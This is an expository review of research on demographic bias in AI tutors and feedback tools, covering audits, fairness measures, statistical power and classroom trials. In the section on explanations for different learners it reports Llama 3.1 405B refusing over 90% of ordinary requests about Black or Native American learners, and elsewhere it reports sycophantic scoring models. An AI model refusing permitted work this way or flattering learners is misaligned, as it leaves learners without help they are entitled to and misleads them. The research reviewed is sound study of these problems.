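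A teacher might reasonably use some of the information in the descriptions. Feedback for pupils described as unmotivated used "let's" and "great" more often, which may be sensible encouragement. A pupil's race gives no comparable information about what an essay needs.

The results for race and gender were less stable than those for learning needs. When the researchers analysed the two essay topics separately, 63–72% of the top words for learning needs and motivation were the same for both topics, compared with 24–38% for race and gender. Near-synonyms account for part of the mismatch. The rest suggests that the feedback a model writes for, say, an Asian pupil depends heavily on the subject of the essay.

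Names alone had weaker effects. Feedback to pupils with Black-associated names used more of the words typical of feedback for Black pupils. Names that were not male or not White were associated with modest increases in the words typical of feedback for unmotivated or learning-disabled pupils. The real background of the essay's author had even weaker effects, often about a tenth as large as those of a description in the prompt. A school that keeps demographic fields out of the prompt would probably avoid most, but not all, of the changes that Tan and colleagues measured.

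#### Gender in the essay and in the prompt

Du and colleagues studied how gendered words in 600 argumentative essays affected the feedback from six models. They measured how much the feedback on paired versions of an essay differed in meaning. Changing male words to female ones produced a statistically significant difference in all six models, with small to medium effects of 0.26 to 0.29 standard deviations. Changing female words to male ones produced no significant difference in any model on the main measure.

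In the other test, the prompt introduced the author as John, Emily or the gender-neutral Alex. DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek-R1-Qwen and Gemini 2.5 Pro showed no significant difference in any of the three comparisons. The other three models each showed at least one, and the effect for John against Emily ranged from 0.20 standard deviations for GPT-5 mini to 1.19 for Llama 3 8B.

Du and colleagues suggest that guardrails make the models with null results ignore a stated gender. But matched feedback in these tests was about as far apart as randomly paired feedback, or further. The same odd pattern appeared in their check with unchanged essays, and it makes both the positive and the null results hard to interpret.

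If the pairs were mixed up, the test could still detect an overall difference between the two sets of feedback, but that difference may not be bias. The swap changed "Seagoing Cowboys" to "Seagoing Cowgirls" in one set of essays, and GPT-4o mini repeated the new phrase in its comments. Greeting John or Emily by name would also produce a difference, and the paper describes no step that removes names or repeated words before measuring.

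The researchers also examined the wording in 50 pieces of feedback per group from two models. They took these from clusters that already differed, so the samples probably overstate the usual gap. In GPT-4o mini's feedback, the score for language supporting the pupil's independence was 28.0 for John, 27.1 for Emily and 25.5 for Alex. The researchers interpret this as more respect for boys' autonomy, but Emily's score is closer to John's than to Alex's. The difference was larger in Llama's feedback, where second-person pronouns such as "you" rose from 8.5 to 15.8 per 100 words after the swap to female words. This made the feedback more personal, but not necessarily less useful.

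### Explanations for different learners

A tutor can also treat learners unequally by choosing material that is too easy or too hard. *LLMs are Biased Teachers* tested this with 27 descriptions covering race, sex and gender, disability, religion, national origin and income. In one task, the model chose among existing explanations at three or five levels of difficulty. In the other, it wrote its own explanations, and the researchers used three readability formulas to estimate their American grade level.

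The explanation had to suit "the student's experience and prior knowledge", but the prompt described the learner only with a label such as "low-income". This encourages the model to guess what the learner knows from the learner's group. The test therefore works well for revealing a model's assumptions, but it doesn't reliably show how often they would affect an ordinary lesson.

The study reports the most bias for income and disability, and the least for sex, gender, race and ethnicity. These rankings are hard to interpret because of how the researchers standardised the scores. If F is the average level of explanation for one group of learners, the formula is

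Z = (F − average of F across related groups) / (standard deviation of F across those groups)

If a model writes for three income groups at grades 8, 10 and 12, the standardised scores are about −1.22, 0 and 1.22. The scores are the same if it writes at grades 10.0, 10.1 and 10.2, a difference hardly any learner would notice. As printed, the formula removes the size of the gap, so a higher bias score for income does not show that income changed the explanations more than race did.

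The direction of the gaps depended on the task. When GPT-4o chose among news articles, it gave women easier texts than men, in line with a common stereotype. But it gave physically disabled learners harder texts than it gave able-bodied learners, which reverses another stereotype. When the three main models wrote their own explanations, they used a lower level for disabled learners. The researchers count both directions as harmful, since learners can be poorly served by texts that are too hard or too easy.

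The researchers sorted the news articles into seven topics and found no evidence that bias patterns differed by topic. Similar patterns appeared when models chose among mathematics problems with solutions, where difficulty depends less on wording.

The written explanations contained more obvious problems. GPT-4o used apples and oranges to explain exchange rates to a low-income learner, but assumed that a high-income learner might know about international business. All the models often answered Hispanic learners in Spanish, although the prompt was in English. In the choosing task, Llama 3.1 405B refused to pick an explanation for more than 90% of requests about Black or Native American learners, but for fewer than 20% of requests about any other group. The refusals were presumably a side effect of training the model to be careful about race, but they leave a learner worse off than a slightly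 unsuitable explanation would.

### Evidence from deployed tools

An AI tutor may have different biases depending on the model it uses, and a company can change that model without changing anything that learners or teachers see. *Evaluating an AI Tutor for Bias Across Different Foundation Models* (Vinodh, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) addresses this practical problem. Zhao and colleagues, whose own audit used research prompts, cite it as an example of research on deployed commercial tutors.

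UPchieve, a non-profit that offers free mathematics tutoring by human volunteers, wanted to know before building AI features whether racial differences in language would influence a model that estimates a learner's skill. Its paper *Investigating Racial Bias in AI-Powered Math Assessments* reports no statistically significant racial bias in the scores. It also reports that the models were sycophantic (too ready to agree with the learner), sensitive to prompt wording, and unreliable. The last two problems make the null result harder to interpret, because random variation in scores can hide a modest gap between groups.

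UPchieve's head of product told the education non-profit Digital Promise that the team had expected serious problems after reading the headlines but "couldn't find any blatant racism" in the models' output. The team later found subtler and more complicated biases, according to Digital Promise's *How Three Organizations Are Using GenAI to Advance Equity* (2024). This is consistent with audits of essay feedback, where most individual comments look acceptable and a pattern appears only across hundreds of them.

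In August 2025, the non-profit Common Sense Media reported racial bias in AI tools that teachers use to write behaviour plans for struggling pupils. Route Fifty's *AI teacher tools display racial bias when generating student behavior plans* (2025) includes a response from developers who did not replicate the finding. The original difference may have been due to chance, or the developers may have used different prompts or since changed the model. Outsiders could tell which explanation is right if both sides published their prompts and all their outputs.

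### Recognising stereotypes in a lesson

*Identifying High-Confidence Social Biases in LLMs for Trustworthy Conversational Tutoring Agents* measured only whether a tutor recognises stereotypes, not whether it treats learners equally. A tutor might recognise every stereotype and still give Marcus fewer hints than Connor, or teach them both the same way but fail to notice when a learner repeats a stereotype.

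The researchers had DeepSeek-V3.1 write 1,844 English-practice conversations, each containing one planted turn based on StereoSet. StereoSet is a public collection of statements that are stereotyped, neutral or anti-stereotyped, meaning that they contradict a common belief about a group. Two expert reviewers discarded 117 conversations in which the planted turn did not fit, which left 1,727. Three models then labelled each conversation. For comparison, the models also labelled StereoSet items outside any lesson.

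| Model | Accuracy on isolated items | Accuracy on lessons | Stated confidence when right | Stated confidence when wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 67.7% | 54.3% | 89.4 | 89.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.7% | 54.9% | 93.4 | 91.2 |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.4% | 49.7% | 96.7 | 93.8 |

Guessing would be right about a third of the time. Confidence scores are for the lessons and run from 0 to 100. Claude and Gemini did much worse on lessons than on isolated items, while GPT-5.1 did poorly on both. The test material could explain part of the drop, since the isolated items came from a separate sample and DeepSeek had rewritten the statements to fit the lessons. When asked to reconsider, the models changed only 0.1% of their answers.

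In the breakdown by label, Claude correctly labelled 55.7% of the stereotyped conversations, 89.8% of the neutral ones and only 17.7% of the anti-stereotyped ones. Anti-stereotyped conversations account for nearly 60% of its errors, so the low accuracy doesn't mean that the models missed half the stereotypes. Failing to label a remark that contradicts a stereotype seems much less harmful than overlooking one that repeats it.

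In a follow-up test, Claude wrote feedback to the learner for 100 of the cases it had misjudged. Human raters rated the feedback highly consistent with Claude's stated confidence in 68% of cases. A learner would therefore often have received a mistaken judgement in confident language. The raters did not assess whether the feedback was biased or treated learners differently.

The results are more directly useful to developers who want a model to screen generated dialogues before training a tutor on them. Suppose 100 of 10,000 dialogues contain a stereotype and the rest are neutral. At the rates in this test, Claude would find about 56 of the 100 and wrongly label about 1,000 of the neutral dialogues as stereotyped or anti-stereotyped. A person would have to read more than 1,000 flagged dialogues to confirm the 56, and the other 44 would stay in the training data.

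## Does short, goal-directed text leave less room for bias?

The argument that tutoring dialogue carries little bias assumes that a generator's bias shows only where the generator can choose freely what to write, and that tutoring turns leave little choice because they are short and serve a task. If both premises hold, the dialogues should carry little bias, and a tutor trained on them should inherit little. The second premise conflates brevity, a fixed goal and a lack of choice, which don't always occur together.

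### Brevity, goals and choice

A worked solution to a long-division problem can take 100 words, but the method determines nearly all of them. Naming the child in a word problem takes one word, and hundreds of names would work. A tutor that has to lead a learner to the answer 12 has a fixed goal, but it can ask a question, give a hint or state the answer.

Entropy, the measure of variety that Suchdev and Lovato applied to names, shows how these properties are related. Suppose many good teachers each wrote the next turn of the same lesson, and treat their replies as the range of acceptable ones. If *h* is the conversation so far and the turn consists of the words w₁ to w_N, the entropy of the whole turn is

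H(turn | *h*) = Σₙ H(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁, *h*)

Each term measures how much the teachers' choice of that word would vary, given the words before it. A short turn has few terms, and a fixed goal makes many of them small, because almost every teacher who has written "3 times 4 is" will write "12" next. The freedom of choice is the sum of these terms, so one large term is enough to make it high. For example, choosing among 64 equally common names adds 6 bits, however short the sentence is.

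The total doesn't show how much each choice matters to a learner. A short turn has room for fewer decisions, but any one of them can still treat learners as unequally as it would in a longer turn. The decision whether to reveal an answer carries at most 1 bit, less than the choice of a name, yet a tutor could reveal the answer to every student named Marcus and to none named Connor.

### Bias without a free choice

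Premise 1 is not quite true as stated, because a model can show bias by getting a fixed task wrong. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024), an OpenAI study of how ChatGPT responds to users with different names, gives an example. Asked "What is 44:4", an early version of GPT-4o mini described this as a ratio of adults to infants when the user was named Melissa, and as a ratio of chromosomes to crossovers in genetic algorithms when the user was named Anthony. The finished model gave both users the same answer, that 44 divided by 4 equals 11.

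The researchers warn against drawing conclusions from one or two replies, but the example shows how bias can enter a short question with one sensible answer. The early model didn't recognise the question as arithmetic, so its replies could vary far more than the task allowed.

Unequal error rates are another exception. Zhou, Wan and colleagues, for example, found that models were less accurate on questions in African American English. A generator that misreads "It ain't nobody left over" will write a bad tutor turn even when the task leaves no room for legitimate choice.

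Premise 1 therefore holds only if the generator understands the learner and can do the task. Strong recent models can mostly do school arithmetic, but it is less certain that they understand learners who write in language varieties the models handle badly.

### OpenAI's study of user names

The best evidence for the argument comes from the main experiment by Eloundou and colleagues. They took 1.1 million opening messages in English that ChatGPT subscribers had sent up to early January 2024 and sorted most of them into 66 tasks, such as debugging code and writing a story. Six OpenAI models then answered the messages as if the users had different names.

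GPT-4o compared pairs of replies, one to a woman's name and one to a man's, without being told which was which. It judged whether giving the first reply to a woman and the second to a man would represent a harmful stereotype, whether the reverse would, or whether neither would. The score was

net rate = share of pairs that fit the stereotype − share that fit it in reverse

The subtraction cancels out differences that arise by chance. One user wanted projects for "ECE", which can stand for early childhood education or for electrical and computer engineering. Suppose a model picks each meaning half the time, regardless of the user's name. In a quarter of the pairs, the woman will get education and the man engineering. In another quarter, the reverse will happen, so the net rate will be zero.

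ChatGPT's choice of meaning depended on the name when the user asked for "5" projects, but not when the researchers changed "5" to "some". The two requests have the same length and goal, so neither length nor goal explains why the name mattered in only one of them.

On a random sample of messages, the net rate of harmful gender stereotypes was below 0.1% for every model. The rate was highest for open-ended tasks, especially story writing, where the oldest model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, exceeded 2%. The other five models stayed below 1% on every task. Subtracting reversed stereotypes to get the net rate makes little difference, since they were only about a tenth as common as ordinary ones across the tasks.

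These results fit premise 1 well, but they are weaker evidence about the effect of brevity. A story is usually both longer and more open-ended than the answer to a mathematics question, and the study did not vary length and open-endedness separately. A better test would add short open-ended tasks, such as naming a character, and long closed ones, such as writing a full worked solution.

The scoring also favors short factual answers, because it automatically counts two identical replies as free of stereotypes, and short answers are more likely to be identical. This advantage is fair, because if Melissa and Anthony both read "44 divided by 4 equals 11", neither is worse off.

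#### The effect of later training

Eloundou and colleagues also compared four finished models with earlier versions of each, on 19 tasks including solving mathematics problems. The earlier versions had not yet gone through reinforcement learning, in which a developer rewards a model for preferred replies. Bias was roughly 3 to 12 times smaller in the finished models.

This supports the argument, because most developers generate dialogues with a finished model. But the earlier versions had already been fine-tuned on example replies, and it was a later stage that reduced the bias. Training a tutor on generated dialogues adds more fine-tuning on example replies after that stage. The study did not test whether the bias would stay lower after this further training.

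OpenAI has repeated the name test on newer models. In the *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), a user gives a name, the model replies, and the user then makes a creative request such as "Write a fairy tale". ChatGPT agent did slightly better than earlier models. For GPT-5.6 in 2026, OpenAI used over 600 prompts that it considered about ten times harder than ordinary requests, then divided the score by ten to estimate bias in normal use.

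The estimate depends on the factor of ten staying the same from model to model. OpenAI chose the prompts because GPT-4o mini had shown high rates of bias on them. A newer model may show more of its bias on other prompts, so it could look better on this set without being less biased overall. The example requests in both tests are also creative, so the repetitions add little evidence about short, closed tasks.

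#### What the name study leaves out

The 0.1% figure counts only differences that depend on the user's name, not all replies that contain a stereotype. If ChatGPT made every nurse in its stories a woman, whether the user was named John or Mary, the net rate would be zero, but a tutor trained on those stories would still learn that nurses are women.

The main measure also did not count tutor moves, such as giving John a hint and Mary the full solution. A second analysis came closer because it covered any consistent difference between GPT-4o mini's replies to men's and women's names. Replies to women's names used simpler language in 52.1% of pairs and were more concise in 51.3%, where 50% would mean no difference. Replies to men's names more often included extra context (51.4%) and specific examples (51.3%).

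A tutor that simplified its explanations for girls would be treating them differently, even if none of its replies contained a stereotype. The evidence of such simplification is weak, though. Human raters agreed with GPT-4o about which reply was simpler only 58% of the time, and the researchers present this analysis mainly as a proof of concept. They found no significant difference in the accuracy or overall quality of the replies.

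Bias also depends on how the model receives the user's name. ChatGPT can store the name in a memory of past chats or read it from a user-written profile. GPT-4o mini's replies contained harmful stereotypes about twice as often with memory as with a profile. The profile comes with instructions describing it as irrelevant to 99% of requests, which may explain the difference. A tutor that stores learners' names in memory could therefore show more bias than one that uses a profile with similar instructions, even if both run on the same model.

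OpenAI's summary of the study, *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT*, acknowledges that information other than a name probably affects ChatGPT's fairness. A learner's dialect is an obvious example. The study's results for race are also less reliable than those for gender. GPT-4o's ratings of harmful stereotypes correlated with human ratings at 0.86 for gender but only 0.34 for comparisons between Hispanic and white names.

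Finally, the main study covered only first messages, whereas tutoring takes many turns. *Conditional Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2026) found that putting a neutral user turn before a question increased measured bias in seven of eight models. Bias rose by about a quarter in Llama 3.1 8B but fell in Claude 3.5 Haiku. These were reasoning biases, such as underestimating how long a task will take, so the result may not extend to gender or racial bias. Still, bias rates measured in first messages may not hold later in a lesson.

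### Short tests and realistic tasks

Critics of the argument might cite *Bias in Language Models* (Lum, Anthis and colleagues, 2024), which found that artificial tests of gender bias did not predict bias in realistic writing. One artificial test asks who "he" is in "The physician hired the secretary because he was overwhelmed with clients", then repeats the question with "she". Another gives the model a fragment such as "accountant is" and compares how likely male and female words are to come next.

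For the realistic tasks, seven models wrote bedtime stories, descriptions of imaginary product users, and reading exercises for learners of English. Each text was about someone in one of 40 occupations. Let p_m be the probability that a text about a given occupation has a male subject, and p_f the probability that it has a female one. Two of the three measures of bias were

skew = average of (p_m − p_f)

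distance from parity = average of |p_m − p_f|

A model that makes every doctor, engineer and carpenter a man and every nurse, teacher and librarian a woman has a skew of 0 over these six occupations, but a distance from parity of 1, the maximum. The third measure was how much more often the subject's gender fitted the stereotype for the occupation than contradicted it.

Among three sizes of Meta's Llama 2, the medium-sized model was the least biased on all the artificial tests. On the realistic tasks, it was the least biased in only two of nine comparisons: distance from parity in the English exercises and skew in the bedtime stories. Picking a model at random would identify the least biased one in three of nine comparisons on average. The pattern was similar for four versions of Google's Flan-PaLM.

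This doesn't show that short text is unsafe. Lum and colleagues compared how the tests ranked the models, and two tests can rank models differently whether both find a lot of bias or very little. The artificial tests also differed from the realistic tasks in more than length. They used contrived sentences and read probabilities directly from the model, whereas the realistic tasks had the model write a passage.

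The results don't show that short text is safe either. Some of the realistic tasks were short too, with limits of 1,000 tokens for stories, 150 for user descriptions and only 100 for English exercises. Which model was least biased also varied among the realistic tasks. A developer choosing a generator should therefore measure bias in the tutoring dialogues themselves rather than rely on a standard bias test or a test of another kind of writing.

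The English exercises are an example of short text that has a fixed goal but still leaves the model a choice. The prompt called for a very short paragraph in simple sentences, with the person's name and plenty of third-person pronouns. It did not specify whether the person was a man or a woman, so each model had to decide.

### Rates per turn and totals

A low rate can still produce many instances in a large dataset. Suppose 0.1% of tutor turns contain a harmful stereotype. This borrows OpenAI's figure only as an illustration, since that figure is a net difference between pairs of replies. In 10,000 dialogues with ten tutor turns each, the total would be

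10,000 × 10 × 0.001 = 100 instances

A dataset the size of SocraTeach, with 35,151 shorter dialogues, would contain about 180 such turns. A reviewer could easily miss them all, because a random sample of 500 turns has about a 61% chance (0.999⁵⁰⁰) of containing none.

The total number of biased instances measures how much there is to find and remove, but their share of the dataset is a better guide to their influence on a trained model. Training averages the model's errors over the examples, so doubling the dataset at the same rate of bias would double the biased instances without increasing their weight in that average.

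The rate of stereotypes in dialogues about a particular group may matter more than the overall rate. If only 500 of the 10,000 dialogues mention that the learner is a girl, and all 100 instances occur in them, stereotypes would make up 2% of the 5,000 turns in those dialogues, while the overall rate would still be 0.1%. The tutor would learn from those 5,000 turns how to respond when a learner is described as a girl.

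Other kinds of bias don't come in individual instances that can be counted this way. Suppose half of the 100,000 turns address boys and half address girls, and the tutor reveals the answer in 30% of turns to boys and 40% of turns to girls. The girls would receive 5,000 more answers than at the boys' rate. A reviewer looking for stereotypes would find none, and nobody could identify which 5,000 turns should have been different.

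### From the dialogues to the trained tutor

According to Step 4, a tutor trained on dialogues with little bias inherits little bias. *Hidden Threat in Synthetic Data* found that a deliberately biased generator passed on its bias through creative text but not through mathematical text. It also found that creative text and code from an ordinary generator lowered measured bias in the one model tested. The first finding supports the argument for mathematics, at least for social stereotypes.

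It is weaker support for a mathematics tutor. Solving a problem doesn't involve deciding how much help a particular learner should get, and the researchers measured stereotyped answers about social groups, not teaching. The second part also doesn't hold for every kind of text. Proskurina and colleagues found that biographies from an ordinary generator widened the accuracy gap between men and women.

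### Four tutoring activities compared

Tutoring includes activities that leave very different amounts of freedom. The table applies the two premises to four of them.

| Activity | What the goal settles | What stays open | Premise 1: bias needs a free choice | Premise 2: little free choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Arithmetic hint | The numbers and the answer | Whether to hint or tell, praise, correction of grammar | Holds if the generator understands the learner | Holds for what the hint mentions, but not for how it teaches |
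| Word problem | The calculation | Names, places, foods, family roles | Holds for a capable generator | Fails for the setting |
| Essay feedback | The essay and the marking criteria | Which faults to raise, in what order and how gently | Holds if the generator understands the pupil's writing | Fails |
| Conversation practice | The language and its level | Topic, characters, opinions, what to correct | Holds if the generator understands the learner | Fails, although the turns may be short |

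**Arithmetic hints** fit the argument best. "What does the 6 count?" contains no name, place or social role, so there is almost nowhere for a stereotype or a cultural default to appear. The generator can still produce the answer instead of that question, unless the developer restricts it, as SocraTeach's list of guiding questions does. Without such a restriction, step 3 depends on whether the balance between questions and answers differs by learner, and the gaps in tutor moves that Zhao, Radmehr and colleagues measured were hard to distinguish from chance.

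**Word problems** are just as short, and their answers are just as fixed, but almost every detail of the story can vary. Even so, the model-written problems that Suchdev and Lovato collected use a narrow range of names. Step 3 therefore fails for cultural defaults, though a problem about cupcakes may carry no harmful stereotype.

The argument is stronger when the developer supplies the problem, as in MathDial, because the generator then doesn't choose the setting. But the dataset still inherits the American settings of GSM8K, so limiting the generator's bias does not necessarily limit the bias in the data.

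**Essay feedback** gives step 3 little support. Its purpose is clear, but two good teachers could write quite different comments on the same essay. One might begin with missing evidence and the other with a vivid example worth keeping. The feedback that Tan and colleagues studied changed its emphasis when the prompt described the pupil differently. Shortening the feedback might even make the choice of emphasis more important, because a tutor that can raise only one point has to decide which one each pupil hears.

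**Conversation practice** is the closest of the four to the open-ended tasks on which Eloundou and colleagues found the most stereotypes. The tutor might ask an English learner to describe a family, order a meal or talk about work, and it has to invent part of the scene. It also has to decide what counts as an error in the learner's English, so it can favour one variety of English even when the topic is harmless.

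Even so, the failure of premise 2 doesn't prove that step 3 is false for conversation practice. All but the oldest of OpenAI's models had net rates of harmful gender stereotypes below 1% when writing stories, which leave at least as much freedom as a practice conversation. A generator could therefore have plenty of freedom and still seldom stereotype a learner. OpenAI's test did not measure whether a generator also corrects, praises and questions all learners alike.

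## Measuring effects on learners and tracing them to training data

An audit can show that a tutor asks Connor more guiding questions than Marcus, but not that Connor learns more. Marcus may ignore the tutor, get help from a friend, or learn just as much from a clear explanation. *From Superficial Outputs to Superficial Learning* treats bias as a risk in the model that can extend to how learners think and behave once they use it.

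How often learners use a tutor limits how much its bias can affect them. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reports a trial in Tennessee schools in which the median pupil messaged Khanmigo, Khan Academy's AI tutor, in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. If Khanmigo, when messaged, revealed the answer 10 percentage points more often to a pupil named Marcus than to one named Connor, the difference would affect fewer than 2 in 100 of those sessions for a typical user. Khan Academy has since redesigned Khanmigo to start automatically during practice, so the same bias could now matter more.

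Learners can also gain unequally from a tutor that treats them all alike, for instance if some struggle to read its replies. Researchers therefore have to measure learning separately from how the tutor treats learners, preferably with a test taken without the tutor. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) mostly used supervised exams on paper. Asking learners how much they know is a poor substitute. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), access to AI raised test scores but not learners' own ratings of their knowledge.

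### Standardised mean difference

Trials use different tests, so researchers usually convert the effect of a tutor into a standardised mean difference:

*d* = (average score with tutor − average score without) / √[(s₁² + s₀²) / 2]

Here s₁ and s₀ are the standard deviations (SDs) of the scores with and without the tutor. If scores follow a normal curve, an effect of 0.25 SD would move a learner from the middle of the class to about the 60th percentile. North and Ormerod used the same formula to compare machine scores with human ones, so a standardised mean difference can measure either a tutor's effect on learning or the difference between machine and human marking.

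An effect size in standard deviations (SD) depends on whose scores are used to calculate the standard deviation. For pupils who joined the Tennessee trial in its first term, Oreopoulos and Low report an effect of 0.072 SD when they divide by the spread of scores in the control group, and 0.058 SD when they divide by the spread among all pupils in the schools. The first figure is larger because the trial covered only pupils in remedial mathematics, whose scores vary less.

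Researchers comparing a tutor's effects on different groups should divide each group's gain by the same standard deviation. Suppose a tutor raises the scores of two groups by 5 marks each, and the standard deviation is 10 marks in one group and 20 in the other. Dividing each gain by its own group's standard deviation gives effects of 0.5 and 0.25, although both groups gained the same number of marks.

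### ABROCA

Some tutoring systems also predict how learners will do, for example to offer help to anyone likely to fail the next problem. Such a system flags every learner whose predicted risk of failing is above a threshold. With a lower threshold, it flags a larger share of the learners who would fail (the true positive rate) but also a larger share of those who would succeed (the false positive rate). Plotting the first rate against the second at every threshold gives the ROC curve. The area under this curve, the AUC, is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect prediction.

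ABROCA, the absolute between-ROC area, measures how far apart the curves of two groups lie:

ABROCA = ∫₀¹ |R_A(*x*) − R_B(*x*)| d*x*

R_A(*x*) and R_B(*x*) are the true positive rates for the two groups at the same false positive rate *x*. If group A's ROC curve is higher on the left by an area of 0.04 and group B's is higher on the right by the same area, the groups have the same AUC but ABROCA is 0.08. ABROCA can detect differences that comparing AUCs would miss.

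Chance can easily produce an ABROCA of 0.08. Borchers and Baker (2024), in *ABROCA Distributions For Algorithmic Bias Assessment*, simulated a model that was equally accurate for both groups, with an AUC of 0.8. The median ABROCA was 0.08 with 100 test cases, 0.04 with 500 and 0.03 with 1,000. With 100 cases, even the bottom of the 95% range was 0.03. This happens because ABROCA uses absolute values, which stop chance differences from cancelling. Averages of |r| in tutor audits have the same problem.

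Borchers (2025), in *Toward Sufficient Statistical Power in Algorithmic Bias Assessment*, tests for bias by shuffling the group labels many times and counting how often the shuffled data give a higher ABROCA than the real data. In simulations with 1,000 test cases, this test had an 80% chance of detecting a real difference only if the two groups' AUCs differed by at least 0.1. For differences of 0.05 or less, even 2,000 cases were far too few. When one group made up 90% of the cases, the test often missed even a difference of 0.1.

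These simulations treat every case as independent. A tutor's records contain many answers from each learner, so the shuffling should keep each learner's answers together when moving them between groups. ABROCA also doesn't show which group the model predicts less well, or whether the help given after a prediction benefits learners.

### Subgroup effects and sample size

The most direct evidence on unequal learning comes from randomised trials. For groups A and B, the difference in effect is

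(A with tutor − A without) − (B with tutor − B without)

where each term is an average score. Subtracting the scores without the tutor removes any gap that would exist anyway.

Estimating this difference takes many more learners than estimating the average effect. Suppose *N* learners take part, half of them get the tutor, and the standard deviation of their scores is 1. The variance of the estimated average effect is

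1 / (*N*/2) + 1 / (*N*/2) = 4 / *N*

If the groups are equal in size, each has *N*/2 learners, so the variance of the estimated effect within a group is 8/*N*. The difference between two such estimates has a variance of 16/*N*, which is four times the variance for the average effect. Detecting a difference as large as the average effect therefore takes four times as many learners, and detecting a difference half as large takes 16 times as many.

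*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* reports a mean effect of 0.19 SD across 14 other experiments. The table shows how many learners a trial would need for an 80% chance of detecting effects of about that size at the 5% significance level.

| What the trial should detect | Learners needed |
| --- | --- |
| An average effect of 0.19 SD | About 870 |
| A difference of 0.19 SD between two equal groups | About 3,500 |
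| The same difference when one group is 10% of learners | About 9,700 |
| A difference of 0.095 SD between two equal groups | About 14,000 |

These figures assume that researchers assign learners to the tutor individually. School trials often assign whole classrooms or grades, and then the factor of four may not apply. Pupils in a classroom share a teacher, which makes the average effect less certain, but much of that uncertainty cancels out when researchers compare boys and girls in the same classroom.

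### Subgroup results in recent trials

Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) describes a trial with 1,763 pupils in 48 classrooms in Sierra Leone, which Google ran with Fab AI, an education technology organisation. Teachers in half the classrooms were to use Gemini's Guided Learning feature in two of their four weekly mathematics lessons for eight weeks. Each pair of pupils shared a device. The average effect was 0.258 SD, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.027 to 0.488.

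The Tennessee trial by Oreopoulos and Low covered 18 middle schools over two school years. Grades assigned to the programme used Khan Academy with Khanmigo in their remedial sessions, while other grades kept their usual mix of teaching and software. The average effect was 0.040 SD per term. The table shows how the effects varied. For prior mathematics and English reading scores, it gives the change in effect per standard deviation increase in the score. Most of the intervals are approximate, calculated from the published standard errors.

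| Trial | Comparison | Difference in effect (SD) | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sierra Leone | Prior mathematics score | +0.195 | 0.07 to 0.32 |
| Sierra Leone | English reading score | −0.027 | −0.15 to 0.09 |
| Sierra Leone | Girls compared with boys | +0.083 | −0.10 to 0.27 |
| Sierra Leone | Grade 8 compared with grade 7 | +0.429 | 0.15 to 0.71 |
| Tennessee | Prior mathematics score | +0.013 | −0.07 to 0.09 |
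| Tennessee | Girls compared with boys | +0.021 | −0.02 to 0.06 |
| Tennessee | Black pupils compared with others | −0.008 | −0.05 to 0.04 |
| Tennessee | Hispanic pupils compared with others | −0.004 | −0.05 to 0.04 |
| Tennessee | Eligible for free or cheaper meals | +0.005 | −0.03 to 0.04 |
| Tennessee | In special education | +0.002 | −0.05 to 0.06 |

In Sierra Leone, stronger pupils gained most. Pupils one standard deviation (SD) above the average in mathematics gained about 0.45 SD, while those one SD below it gained about 0.06 SD. Google suspects that motivation, digital skills and reading hold weaker pupils back, though its results show no clear difference in gains by reading score. School grade may also explain part of the pattern. Both grades took the same tests, and the estimated effect was 0.35 SD in grade 8 but slightly negative in grade 7. The grade 7 estimate comes from only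 16 classrooms, too few for a reliable margin of error.

The results by gender show that final scores alone can mislead. Girls finished 0.315 SD behind boys with the same earlier scores in classrooms without Gemini, and 0.232 SD behind in classrooms with it. A researcher who looked only at the classrooms with Gemini might conclude that it had not helped girls, although the central estimate is that they gained at least as much as boys.

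Google reports no breakdown by ethnicity or home language. The trial also gives little evidence about cultural defaults, because the teacher training showed how to mention Sierra Leone and the pupils' grade in prompts. Google classified 76.4% of Gemini's messages as guiding questions and 2.1% as direct solutions, but it couldn't match conversations to individual test scores because pupils shared devices. The trial therefore can't be used to link unequal treatment with unequal learning.

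The Tennessee estimates are all close to zero, but their intervals are wide relative to the average effect. Oreopoulos and Low note that they can rule out only differences larger than roughly 0.05 SD, and the whole programme added 0.040 SD per term. The data are therefore compatible with Black pupils gaining nothing, or with their gaining about twice as much as other pupils. The breakdown does not cover home language. Pupils also seldom messaged Khanmigo, Khan Academy's AI tutor, so gains on Khan Academy would probably be similar across groups even if the tutor treated them unequally.

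A third trial, reported in *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance* (Liu, Sweet and colleagues, 2026), tested a tutor built into courses at a large American public university, with 2,379 undergraduates and 30 instructors. Among sections of the same course, access to the tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 SD and activity on the course website by 0.90 SD. The estimated losses were greater for students who were the first in their family to go to university.

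That difference could come from something other than the tutor's replies. If first-generation students depend more on ordinary course activities, the same drop in participation would harm them more. To find out, researchers would need to audit the tutor with "first-generation student" as the cue and consider the findings alongside the results of the trial.

### Separating the possible causes of a tutor's bias

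Suppose an audit finds that a tutor reveals the answer to students named Marcus more often than to students named Connor. The synthetic dialogues may have caused this bias, but the original model may already have had it from pretraining. Later training on people's preferences could also have added it, or the system prompt could have brought it out. An audit of the finished tutor can't distinguish between these causes.

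A controlled experiment could. It needs several versions of one model that differ only in their training data.

1. Choose an open model that already follows instructions, and keep one copy as it is.
2. Fine-tune a second copy on dialogues in which people wrote the tutor's turns.
3. Fine-tune a third copy on matched dialogues in which a generator wrote the tutor's turns.
4. Give all three the same system prompt and run the same counterfactual audit on each.
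5. Repeat the fine-tuning several times with different random settings, because two training runs on the same data can produce different gaps.

Matching the datasets is the difficult part. SocraTeach and MathDial, for example, differ in their problems, mistakes and length as well as in who wrote the tutor's turns. A better method would start from MathDial alone and have the generator write its own reply at each tutor turn, given the problem and the conversation so far. The human-written and generated datasets would then have the same inputs and differ only in the target replies. The generator shouldn't have to choose the same tutor move as the human teacher, because bias can enter through that choice.

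The invented figures below show how often each version reveals the answer.

| Version | To Marcus | To Connor | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original model | 34% | 30% | 4 points |
| Trained on human turns | 25% | 20% | 5 points |
| Trained on generated turns | 29% | 20% | 9 points |

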